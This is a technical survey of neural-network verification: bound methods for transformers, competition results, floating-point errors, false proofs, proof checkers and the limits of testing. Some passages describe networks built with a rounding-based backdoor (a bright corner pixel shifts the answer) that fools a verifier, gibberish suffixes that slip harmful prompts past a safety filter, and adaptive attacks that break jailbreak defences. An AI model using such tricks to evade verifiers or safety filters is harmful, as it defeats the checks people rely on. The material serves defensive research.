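Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, mix the two upper planes instead. Calling them $U_1$ and $U_2$, they start from the identity

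$$\min(U_1, U_2) = U_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(U_1 - U_2).$$

The left side is the better of the two bounds at every point, but it isn't linear. Replacing the ReLU with its usual lower bound, $\alpha$ times its input, gives

$$(1-\alpha)\,U_1 + \alpha\,U_2, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

which is a single plane and a valid bound for every such $\alpha$. With $\alpha = \tfrac12$ in the example, the bound is simply 1 and the worst gap falls from 4 to 2. The best $\alpha$ depends on what the rest of the network does with the product, so their tool, BuFFeT, can set it by gradient steps. The method borrows the adjustable slopes of ReLU verification for a function that has no ReLU in it.

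### What each part of a transformer does to bounds

A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of a picture, and represents each token as a vector. It multiplies each vector by fixed weights to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Linear bounds represent this step exactly. Attention then computes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j .$$

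The score $s_{ij}$, which measures how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$, is a sum of $d$ products in which both factors depend on the input. Doubling the allowed change to the input roughly doubles the range of each factor and roughly quadruples the worst gap of each product.

The middle formula is softmax, which turns the scores into weights that are positive and add up to one. Every weight depends on every score in its row. Bounding each weight separately discards the constraint that they add up to one.

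The last formula multiplies the weights by the values. Both are uncertain and depend on the same input, so errors from the scores combine with errors from the values.

Most transformers also apply layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a token's vector from each entry and divides by the standard deviation. The subtraction is linear, but the division is hard to bound tightly when the standard deviation might be small. Suppose a vector has five entries, one of them differs from the average by at most 1, and the standard deviation lies between 0.1 and 2. Dividing the intervals puts the result between −10 and 10, but the true result always lies between −2 and 2, because no entry in a list of five numbers can be more than two standard deviations from the average.

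Experiments usually avoid the division in layer normalisation. The transformers in the verification competition use batch normalisation instead, which is linear because it divides by a constant fixed after training. The standard models of Liu and colleagues leave out the division.

After attention, the transformer adds the result to the original vector, a linear step, and passes the sum through a small feedforward network with ReLU or GELU neurons. The model repeats this block many times, and each block starts with the loosened bounds from the one before.

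### An exact answer for softmax

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) removed one source of this looseness. Its method assumes the verifier already has an interval for each score and a fixed coefficient $c_j$ for each weight $a_j$, usually a lower bound on what token $j$ contributes to the final result. The task is then to find the smallest value of $\sum_j c_j a_j$.

With the other scores fixed, this sum is monotonic in each score, so its smallest value occurs with every score at one end of its interval. That leaves $2^K$ combinations for $K$ tokens. But the sum is smallest when the tokens with the smallest coefficients get as much weight as possible, so the verifier can sort the tokens by increasing coefficient and check only the $K+1$ combinations that set the first $j$ scores to their maximum and the rest to their minimum, for $j$ from $0$ to $K$.

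Take three tokens with coefficients 0, 1 and 2, and let every score lie between −1 and 1:

| Scores set high | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| first | 0.32 |
| first two | 0.60 |
| all three | 1 |

The exact minimum is 0.32. Bounding the three weights separately gives only 0.19, because that calculation lets every weight with a positive coefficient be as small as possible at the same time. With 16 tokens, the method checks 17 combinations instead of 65,536.

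This bound is the best possible from the intervals and coefficients alone, so improving it requires other information, such as the fact that two scores cannot both be high for the same input. In a small test with a single row of attention, loose bounds on the values accounted for about three-quarters of the remaining gap.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built the method into a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on transformers with a single block. These are the shares of images they could prove robust:

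| Task | Allowed change per pixel | CROWN | With exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling 0 from 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Telling 0 from 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten types of clothing | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Grey versions of colour photographs, ten classes | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The digit models contain attention and a linear classifier, and their percentages cover only images that the model classified correctly. The last two models, for clothing and photographs, also have the small ordinary network after attention. Their percentages count every misclassified image as a failure, and the models correctly classify only 70.8% of clothing images and 34.6% of photographs.

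The improvement is large in every row, but the proved share drops steeply as the task becomes more realistic. On the first task, a proof requires a positive lower bound on the margin between the two classes. CROWN's average bound was 1.9 for an allowed change of 0.02, −8.3 for 0.03 and −74.5 for 0.05. The exact softmax method's average bounds were much higher, at 4.6, 2.4 and −2.1, but it too had a negative average at 0.05.

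Better bounds also outperformed splitting on two sets of 24 small attention problems. With ten minutes per problem, branch and bound proved 12 in the first set and 7 in the second. The exact softmax method proved 15 and 12, in under 0.05 seconds each. But it did worse than adjustable slopes on a block with a residual connection and an allowed change of 0.03, proving 33.7% of the properties compared with 41.0%.

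### Deeper models and real text

Liu and colleagues tested deeper transformers, with up to six layers and vectors of 512 numbers, that classify film and business reviews as positive or negative. They also tested TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model with about 14.5 million parameters. Roughly two-thirds of those parameters are in the table that turns words into vectors, and the proofs start after that table.

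The property was that changing one word's vector by a total of at most $\epsilon$ does not change the verdict. For each of 1,400 tasks, Liu and colleagues searched for the largest $\epsilon$ that each method could prove. BuFFeT did about as well as the 2020 method on one-layer models, but it proved an $\epsilon$ up to 3.6 times as large on six-layer models and up to about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT. The version with gradient steps did worse than the 2020 method on only one task.

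BuFFeT was also 33 to 97 times slower than the old method. On the six-layer models for film reviews, the old method took 11 seconds on average and BuFFeT took 16 minutes. A simpler version, which chooses $\alpha$ by comparing areas as DeepPoly does, took 13 seconds and proved an $\epsilon$ up to 1.8 times as large.

A larger $\epsilon$ is better, but we can't tell from $\epsilon$ alone whether the proof covers anything useful. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region around a word's vector may contain few or no meaningful words apart from the original. The proof would then cover many vectors that no sentence can produce.

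Bounds are unnecessary when only a single word is replaced, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 100,000 replacements and the model can be run on all of them. Proofs become valuable when several words can change at once. Ten positions with 50 synonyms each allow almost $10^{17}$ sentences, too many to run one by one.

### The competition's vision transformers

The 2026 competition included two vision transformers that classify small colour photographs:

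| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patches per picture | 4 | 16 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 59.8% | 62.2% |

The benchmark's two models have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and trained both on images altered by adversarial attacks. Each colour value may change by up to 1/255. Each model is tested on 100 images, with a time limit of 100 seconds per image.

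These are the numbers of properties that the tools reported as proved, out of 200:

| Tool | Proofs |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

If all its proofs are correct, ACT, from the University of New South Wales, solved the whole transformer benchmark. Its results on other benchmarks are a reason for caution: it solved 49 of 200 problems on the benchmark of photographs with 100 classes, where α,β-CROWN solved 160, and it gave ten answers on other benchmarks that were incorrect or lacked the required counterexample. The transformer benchmark is unlikely to expose such errors because its proposers removed every picture that a strong attack could break, and Ladner and colleagues warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. Until someone checks ACT's proofs, α,β-CROWN's 123 is the safer figure.

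Neither figure is a certified accuracy. The proposers also removed the images that simple bounds could verify, so the share for an ordinary test set could be higher or lower.

### Steady progress or a hopeless gap

Verification appears to be catching up. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) traces earlier steps, starting with POPQORN, which used planes to bound the products inside recurrent networks. Later tools applied zonotopes to recurrent networks and then to transformers. Since then, newer methods have replaced loose softmax bounds with an exact solution for given intervals and made the planes that bound products adjustable. These improvements can be combined because each tightens the bounds on a different part of the transformer block.

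Computing the bounds is fast enough to allow much larger models. The 2020 method takes only seconds for six layers. Size alone does not prevent verification. Another 2026 benchmark contains image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some built with vision transformers, and the two best tools settled 20 of its 21 problems. These networks have only five inputs, however, each confined to a small range.

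The first reason to doubt that the methods carry over is scale. The largest open language models have around a trillion parameters, about 13 million times as many as the competition's transformers and 70,000 times as many as TinyBERT. They have dozens of layers and process many thousands of tokens, while the competition's models process 4 or 16 patches. The number of attention scores grows with the square of the number of tokens, from 256 per head for 16 tokens to ten billion per head for 100,000.

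The looseness that builds up from layer to layer is a more serious problem than size, and products make it worse. Recent methods have improved results by factors of two to four on many tasks, but if the error keeps multiplying, a constant-factor improvement only lets them handle a few more layers. The published results don't show how quickly the error grows in models with dozens of layers, and there is little reason to expect the growth to be slow.

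The progress is already useful for small transformers, such as one that helps to steer a vehicle. For language models, the sceptics currently have the stronger argument. Tighter bounds on the same kind of region would not be enough, because the regions in these experiments contain either tiny changes to pixels or changes to vectors that may not correspond to any text.

### What people certify around language models

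For language models, researchers have turned to guarantees that do not depend on the network's equations. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi survey several of these, including Erase-and-Check, a wrapper by Kumar and colleagues that screens prompts for harmful requests.

Suppose an attacker appends up to 30 tokens of gibberish to a harmful prompt so that a safety filter no longer flags it. Erase-and-Check runs the filter on the full prompt and on 30 shortened versions, with the last token erased, then the last two, and so on, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of these versions is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter flags the original, Erase-and-Check rejects the attacked prompt whatever tokens the attacker added.

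This is a proof, and it holds for a filter of any size because it doesn't depend on the filter's internals. But it covers only harmful prompts that the filter recognises without the gibberish, and it doesn't cover how the language model replies to a prompt that gets through. The wrapper also runs the filter 31 times per prompt, so the filter has 31 chances to reject a harmless one.

Other researchers verify the filter itself. The competition's sentence-classification benchmark, safeNLP, uses filters that recognise medical questions or questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a small network classifies a version of that vector reduced to 30 numbers. Each sentence has a box, the smallest that contains the vectors of generated rewordings with the same meaning. The verifier checks whether the filter gives the right answer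 everywhere in the box.

This fits language better than a small ball around one word. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved the property for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in all the others. But each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof covers another rewording only if that rewording's vector falls inside the box, and the language model that computes the vector remains unverified.

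Statistical certificates bound how often the language model's actual replies fail on prompts drawn from a stated distribution, such as prompts that differ only in the group a person belongs to. They have the same limits as the conformal guarantees for image networks.

AgentSpec and similar tools monitor AI agents at runtime. For example, a rule might forbid deleting a file without the user's approval. The guarantee applies to the agent's sequence of actions, known as a trace, and covers only harms that someone has written a rule for.

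Another option is to verify a simpler program in place of the transformer. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses C-RASP, a small language for programs that count symbols in a text. For instance, to check whether brackets match, a program counts the opening and closing brackets so far. It rejects the text if the closing brackets ever outnumber the opening ones or if the totals differ at the end.

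Their tools learn such a program from examples and pass it to a model checker, which can prove facts about texts of every length. For each benchmark, learning and checking together took at most 300 seconds. No general method of this kind exists for transformers themselves, because verifying them is undecidable, according to proofs cited by Jiang and colleagues. Checking C-RASP programs is also undecidable in general, so the model checker can fail on some programs. There is no known way to translate an ordinary trained transformer into C-RASP, so the proof applies only to the learned program, and the only evidence that the transformer behaves the same way comes from testing.

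### What would show that the gap is closing

Verifying a network with more parameters would be weak evidence that the methods carry over, as the VGG16 results showed. A proof covering every combination of synonyms at ten or more positions would be more convincing, if it held for a standard language model of a few hundred million parameters with its softmax and layer normalisation intact. The test sentences should be an ordinary sample, without the filtering that competition benchmarks use, so that the share proved robust can be compared with the share that attacks break.

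It would be even more informative to train the same design with 3, 6, 12 and 24 layers and try to prove the same property of each. If the share of cases proved fell only slightly with each doubling of depth, more computing power could close most of the remaining gap. If it fell sharply at 12 layers, as the growth of the bounds suggests it might, faster computers would not help much, and verifiers would need a way to stop error from accumulating across layers.

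## Whether a proof about the equations holds for the program that runs

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. A deployed network uses rounded arithmetic, and its outputs can depend on the order of operations, the software library and the chip. A proof about the equations may therefore not hold for the program that runs. The verifier is also a program, and its own rounding errors and bugs can make its results wrong even for the equations.

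### How the order of a sum changes the result

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The 64-bit format keeps about 16 decimal digits. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, illustrate the effect with a sum of three numbers:

$$(10^{20} + 2020) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad (10^{20} - 10^{20}) + 2020 = 2020.$$

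Near $10^{20}$, neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers are 16,384 apart, so adding 2020 has no effect. Rounding also changes results for ordinary numbers, though by much less. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. If the output must not exceed 0.6, the program meets that requirement only when it adds in the second order.

A neuron in a large network may add thousands of products, and the order of addition can change the result. ONNX, the usual file format for networks, does not specify that order. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists other reasons why the same network can give different results. Parallel processors combine partial sums in varying orders. Libraries choose between several algorithms for the same convolution, and on a graphics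 processor the choice can change from one run to the next. Some libraries merge layers to save time, and different systems round functions such as the exponential differently.

Rounding usually doesn't invalidate a proof. On the two-neuron network, the largest output is 0.5 below the limit of 2.5, and 64-bit rounding changes the output by less than $10^{-15}$. A proof about the equations may fail to hold for the program only when the margin is about as small as the rounding error.

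### Verified images that the program gets wrong

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, went looking for such margins. They trained one small convolutional network on handwritten digits and another on colour photographs. For each, they picked 32 test images around which MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier, had proved the network robust. They then attacked each image as follows:

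1. Darken the image until the proof only just succeeds, so that darkening it by another ten-millionth would make the verifier report a counterexample.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed change that brings the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixels, staying within the allowed region, and keep those that reduce the margin.

They ran the attack on five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. These are the numbers of images for which the program gave a wrong answer that MIPVerify had ruled out:

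| How the program computes convolutions | Digits, out of 32 | Photographs, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. It worked most often on the Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors. Because the first step moves each image to the edge of what the verifier can prove, the success rate doesn't measure how often proofs fail on ordinary images. But in those 82 cases, the claim that no allowed input is misclassified was false for the running program.

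Bound propagation was harder to exploit. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits but for none of the darkened ones, because its loose bounds act as an accidental safety margin. Jia and Rinard warn that adding such a margin on purpose, for example by verifying changes of up to 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, guarantees nothing, since a network's weights can magnify a rounding error to any size. They showed this by constructing a network whose deciding neuron stays off by the narrowest possible margin. CROWN verified the network as robust, but the attack succeeded on all five implementations.

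### Networks built to deceive a verifier

Zombori and colleagues assumed an attacker who designs the network and submits it for certification. Their network depends on one neuron that computes $\omega - \omega + 1$ for inputs up to 0.5, where $\omega$ is at least $2^{54}$, or about 18 quadrillion. The deployed program adds the 1 last, so the neuron outputs 1 and the network predicts one class. For larger inputs, the neuron outputs 0 and the network predicts a second class. If a solver adds the 1 to $\omega$ before subtracting, the 1 is lost to rounding. The neuron then appears to output 0 for every input, and the network appears to predict only the second class.

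They tried 8,500 combinations of weights with three solvers inside MIPVerify, which wrongly reported every time that no input changed the class. Because an inspector would notice a weight of 18 quadrillion, they also built a version that spreads it over 50 layers as a product of weights averaging about 2. All three solvers still gave the wrong answer in more than 95% of trials at the smallest $\omega$, and in every trial at larger values.

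Next they used this neuron to build a backdoor into a classifier of handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to its answer, turning a 3 into a 4. The verification covered changes of up to 0.1 to each pixel, which is enough to trigger the backdoor on any image, so the true error rate under attack was 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

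Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence, which is to change every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value so that the two large weights no longer cancel. About half the time, this permanently disables the switch. Otherwise the switch still works but no longer depends on rounding, and in their test the verifier detected it on 98.3% of the images. The changes did not affect the classifier's ordinary accuracy. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks would get past this defence.

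### What outward rounding does and does not cover

Rounding bounds outward, as PyRAT does in its CPU-only sound mode, protects a verifier from its own rounding errors. For $(1 + \omega) - \omega$ with $\omega = 2^{54}$, it gives the interval [0, 4], which contains the true answer, 1. A verifier that rounds this way would not miss the second class, which MIPVerify missed.

However, bounds that are correct for the equations can still be wrong for the program. If the verifier subtracts first, it computes $(\omega - \omega) + 1$ and gets exactly [1, 1]. A deployed program that adds first will output 0, which is outside the interval. In 2025, researchers exploited this difference by building networks that behave as the equations predict in some environments but swap the classes in another. Even verifiers that are sound for real arithmetic give wrong results for these networks.

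For a proof to cover the program, the verifier has to follow the program's order of operations. An engineer who switches to a faster convolution algorithm or a lower-precision chip may then need a new proof. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend stating which implementations a verifier's proofs cover.

### How wrong verdicts come to light

A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample, because exposing it requires a real counterexample, and nobody may have found one. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in the vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound. In 2026, ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200 on the same benchmark.

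Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, tested verifiers on problems with counterexamples they had planted. They trained 26 small networks on random data to misclassify the planted inputs by only a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else nearby. They then ran strong attacks, including projected gradient descent with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every problem in which an attack succeeded, which left 206 hidden counterexamples. In the two networks they examined closely, the planted inputs were on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classifies correctly. The benchmark also includes problems without planted counterexamples, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

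Three of the tested verifiers reported false proofs:

| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh | 10 of 18 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | vision transformer | 19 of 20 |

The first two tools shared a bug because both used the auto_LiRPA library. Average pooling replaces each small block of values with its average, and the library treated neighbouring blocks as if they never overlapped. When they did overlap, it computed wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspected a fault in how their tool used the Gurobi solver, but the exact cause remained unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no false proofs, although neither could handle the vision transformers.

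The bug in auto_LiRPA was unrelated to rounding. It also makes comparing verifiers' answers, the usual way to check them, less reliable, because two tools that share a library can give the same wrong answer.

The competition now includes problems with known answers. Kaulen and colleagues report that every problem in the 2025 version of SoundnessBench had a counterexample, so any reported proof probably meant a bug. The 3-SAT benchmark has the same purpose, with 50 puzzles that have a solution and 50 that do not.

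### How the 2026 competition judged counterexamples

Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. In earlier years, the organisers accepted small violations of any constraint, including the limits on the inputs. This changed the problem slightly, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct.

Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. A counterexample's input had to be within its limits, with no tolerance. The organisers then ran the network on that input on a CPU, using a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime. If the output met the failure condition exactly, the counterexample was correct and any tool that had reported a proof was wrong. If the output missed the condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still earned full points, but its answer did not count against tools that had reported a proof.

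Suppose the failure condition on the two-neuron network is "$y$ is at least 2.00005". The largest output is 2, so no counterexample exists, and a tool that proves this earns 10 points. A tool that returns $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ as a counterexample also earns 10 points, although the output there is 0.00005 too small to meet the condition. The organisers acknowledge that no answer to such cases holds for every implementation, because their own reference program also rounds.

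Eight tools gave answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Incorrect or unsupported answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

These counts combine false proofs with faulty counterexamples, which are much less dangerous. Agate's developer, David Shriver, reported a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The results fit this explanation, since all 254 of Agate's correct answers were proofs.

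The other five tools, including PyRAT and Vibecheck, had no such answers. This is only weak evidence that they are sound, because a false proof counts as correct unless some tool refutes it. SobolBox, which never proves anything, still had only two answers marked as wrong.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier can also produce a proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. If the checker is correct, it will reject any faulty proof caused by errors in the verifier. Marabou produces such proofs using the Farkas lemma. According to the Farkas lemma, if a set of linear constraints has no solution, one can multiply the constraints by suitable numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction.

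Take the search for $y \ge 2.5$ on the two-neuron network, in the case where both neurons are on. With Marabou's extra variables $s_1 = h_1 - z_1$ and $s_2 = h_2 - z_2$, the equations are

$$\begin{aligned}
h_1 + h_2 - y &= 0, \\
h_1 - z_1 - s_1 &= 0, \\
h_2 - z_2 - s_2 &= 0, \\
x_1 + x_2 - z_1 &= 0, \\
x_1 - x_2 - z_2 &= 0.
\end{aligned}$$

Multiplying them by 1, −1, −1, 1 and 1 and adding gives

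$$2x_1 + s_1 + s_2 - y = 0.$$

In this case, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are zero, $x_1$ is at most 1 and $y$ is at least 2.5. The left side is therefore at most −0.5 and cannot equal zero. The five multipliers are the whole proof for this case. The checker only has to multiply, add and compare, though the solver may have needed a lot of computation to find the multipliers.

A complete proof is a tree in which each branching point records a split and each end point holds the multipliers for one case. The tree for this rule has two splits and three end points. The checker confirms that the splits cover every possibility and that each set of multipliers gives a contradiction.

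Marabou's original checker was itself an unverified C++ program that used floating-point numbers. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, wrote a new one in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. It uses exact arithmetic, and they proved in Imandra that whenever it accepts a proof, no counterexample exists. They tested it on a collision-avoidance network with 137 ReLUs and a robot controller with 32. These are the average times per problem:

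| | Collision avoidance | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| Problems checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou finds the proof | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Original checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every proof. Checking a proof with Imandra took almost five times as long as finding it, which is acceptable for a safety-critical controller of this size. However, the test included only proofs smaller than five megabytes, and some of Marabou's optimisations were turned off.

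Checkable proofs are less promising for larger problems. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) explains that proofs take up a lot of memory and that verifiers have to switch off any optimisation the proof format does not support. The proof tree also grows with every split. α,β-CROWN's drone proof went through more than a billion cases, so a proof in this form would need hundreds of millions of sets of multipliers. Elboher and colleagues propose merging similar neurons to make a smaller network, then proving both that the smaller network obeys the rule and that its outputs cover those of the original, but they had not yet implemented this method. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring checkable proofs in the competition is a longer-term goal.

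Exact arithmetic makes the Imandra checker reliable about the equations, but the deployed network still rounds. Checking the proof would have exposed the pooling bug if the checker had the right equations for pooling. A checked proof would not rule out the misclassified images that Jia and Rinard found.

### What would close the gap

Testing the deployed system avoids the problem, but only for the inputs tried. If the library can choose a different algorithm on the next run, even repeating a test may give a different result.

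One direct solution is to verify the code that runs. Tools for checking ordinary software can do this in principle, but Cordeiro and colleagues report that these tools struggle with the size and complexity of neural network code.

Another approach is to make the arithmetic simple enough for the equations to describe it exactly. Many deployed networks already use 8-bit integers to save memory and power. Integer sums give the same result in any order as long as they don't overflow, which removes the main source of discrepancies. The verifier must then handle integers and the rounding steps between layers, but most leading tools were built for real numbers. Jia and Rinard suggest a related method for other networks. If every weight and neuron output is a multiple of 0.01, each exact sum of products is a multiple of 0.0001. Rounding the program's sum to the nearest multiple of 0.0001 then recovers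 the exact sum, as long as the program's error is below 0.00005.

For ordinary floating-point networks, a verifier could widen its bounds to allow for every order of addition. A standard estimate puts the error in a sum of $n$ products at no more than about

$$n \times u \times (\text{the sum of their absolute values}),$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error of a single rounding. For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 100, this gives about 0.006 in 32-bit arithmetic, which a proof can often afford. If the program keeps its sums in 16 bits, the estimate is about 49, which is useless. Algorithms such as Winograd do more than reorder the sum and would need their own estimate.

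How much of this an engineer needs depends on where the network comes from. Someone who trained the network has little reason to fear a hidden switch, and the false proofs in SoundnessBench suggest that coding errors in the verifier are a bigger worry than rounding. A second verifier that shares no code with the first is a sensible precaution in that case. An authority that certifies networks from strangers should treat rounding as a means of attack and certify each network only for a specific program, library and chip.

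## How much testing without a failure can establish

Testing the deployed program avoids these rounding problems, but drawing conclusions about untested inputs is harder. A long run of passed tests gives an upper limit on how often the program fails, provided that the tests resemble real use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a fraction $p$ of the inputs it will meet in use, and testers draw $n$ inputs independently from the same source. Each test passes with probability $1-p$, so all of them pass with probability

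$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

A program with a failure rate of $p = 3/n$ has about a 5% chance of passing all $n$ tests, and a program with a higher failure rate has a smaller chance. If a program passes all $n$ tests, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most $3/n$. For 99% confidence, the bound is $4.6/n$.

A thousand tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. At 120 milliseconds per prediction, the image classifier VGG-16 would need about 100 hours to run them on one graphics card. Checking whether the three million answers are right could take far longer.

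On the two-neuron network, the false rule "$y$ is at most 1.99" fails on about 0.25% of the square, so it passes a thousand random tests about 8% of the time.

The formula doesn't depend on the network's size or activation functions, but it holds only if the tests are independent and come from the same distribution as real inputs. Ten sensor readings taken within one second are not independent, so they provide closer to one test's worth of evidence than ten.

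### Why ultra-high reliability is out of reach

Aircraft software may have to meet a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would have to wait, on average, to see a single failure of a system that only just met this requirement:

| Copies running at once | Expected wait |
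|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These figures assume that a test takes as long as real operation. Butler and Finelli accept that faster tests would help, but consider them unrealistic for real-time systems. This objection is weaker for small neural networks. With ten inputs per second, the requirement allows about 2.8 failures per quadrillion inputs, so the rule of three requires about a quadrillion tests. An aircraft network with 13,000 weights needs roughly 26,000 arithmetic operations per run, so a graphics card that performs ten trillion operations a second could run all the tests in about a month.

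A quadrillion realistic inputs would have to come from a simulator. If the simulator leaves out a situation that arises once in a trillion inputs, no number of simulated tests will show how the network handles it.

Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to reduce the number of tests needed. One uses reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the bugs that testers have already fixed. In one program, removing six bugs cut the failure rate per input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 bugs were fixed, but the last of them would take about 340,000 years to find.

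The other idea is to have several teams write the same program and use the majority output. If three versions fail independently, each once in a million runs, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion. However, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Networks trained on the same data probably share failures too, so we can't simply multiply their failure probabilities.

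### Whether coverage predicts failures

Neuron coverage can reach 100% too easily to help testers establish more with fewer tests. On the two-neuron network, the single input $x_1 = 0.5$, $x_2 = 0$ turns on both neurons and gives an output of 1, so the false rule "$y$ is at most 1.99" passes with full coverage.

Larger networks can behave the same way. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron, and reports that unusual failures could still be found after coverage reached 100%. By contrast, Pei and colleagues found that all 10,000 standard test images of handwritten digits together activated only 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in their three digit-recognition networks. Testers choose the threshold at which a neuron counts as activated, so a coverage figure means little by itself.

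In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher coverage helps find faults. They added a term rewarding higher coverage to standard attacks. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the networks towards a narrower set of answers.

Yan and colleagues reported in the same year that coverage-guided tests exposed fewer defects than gradient attacks. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated this result with a larger model and sharper images. It also found that retraining on gradient attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-guided tests exposed. Coverage-guided tests may therefore be worth running because they find different failures, but high coverage is poor evidence that few failures remain.

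### Defences that passed weak attacks

A failed attack is also weaker evidence than it seems. If projected gradient descent finds no failure from a thousand random starting points, the rule of three shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 0.3% of starting points would lead that attack to a failure. A different attack may succeed from nearly all of them.

Defensive distillation, an early example, trains a second network on the class probabilities that the first one produces. It cut the success rate of one existing attack from about 95% to under 0.5%. As Marijan and Gotlieb recount, Carlini and Wagner defeated it in 2017 with new attacks that succeeded every time in their main tests.

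Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained a common cause in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the failures. Suppose a defence rounds each input to the two-neuron network to the nearest 0.01. The output then changes in small jumps and is flat in between, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack never moves. The input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ still gives 2. An attacker who ignores the rounding when computing the gradient, but keeps it when running the network, reaches an output of 2 in the same three steps as before.

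Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on such effects. They broke six of these completely and one partly. Their paper also lists warning signs that an attack is faulty, such as failing even when it may change the picture without limit, or missing failures that random search finds.

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more published defences, although most of the developers had tried to design attacks against their own method. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defences that protect language models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and hidden instructions. For most of these defences, the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

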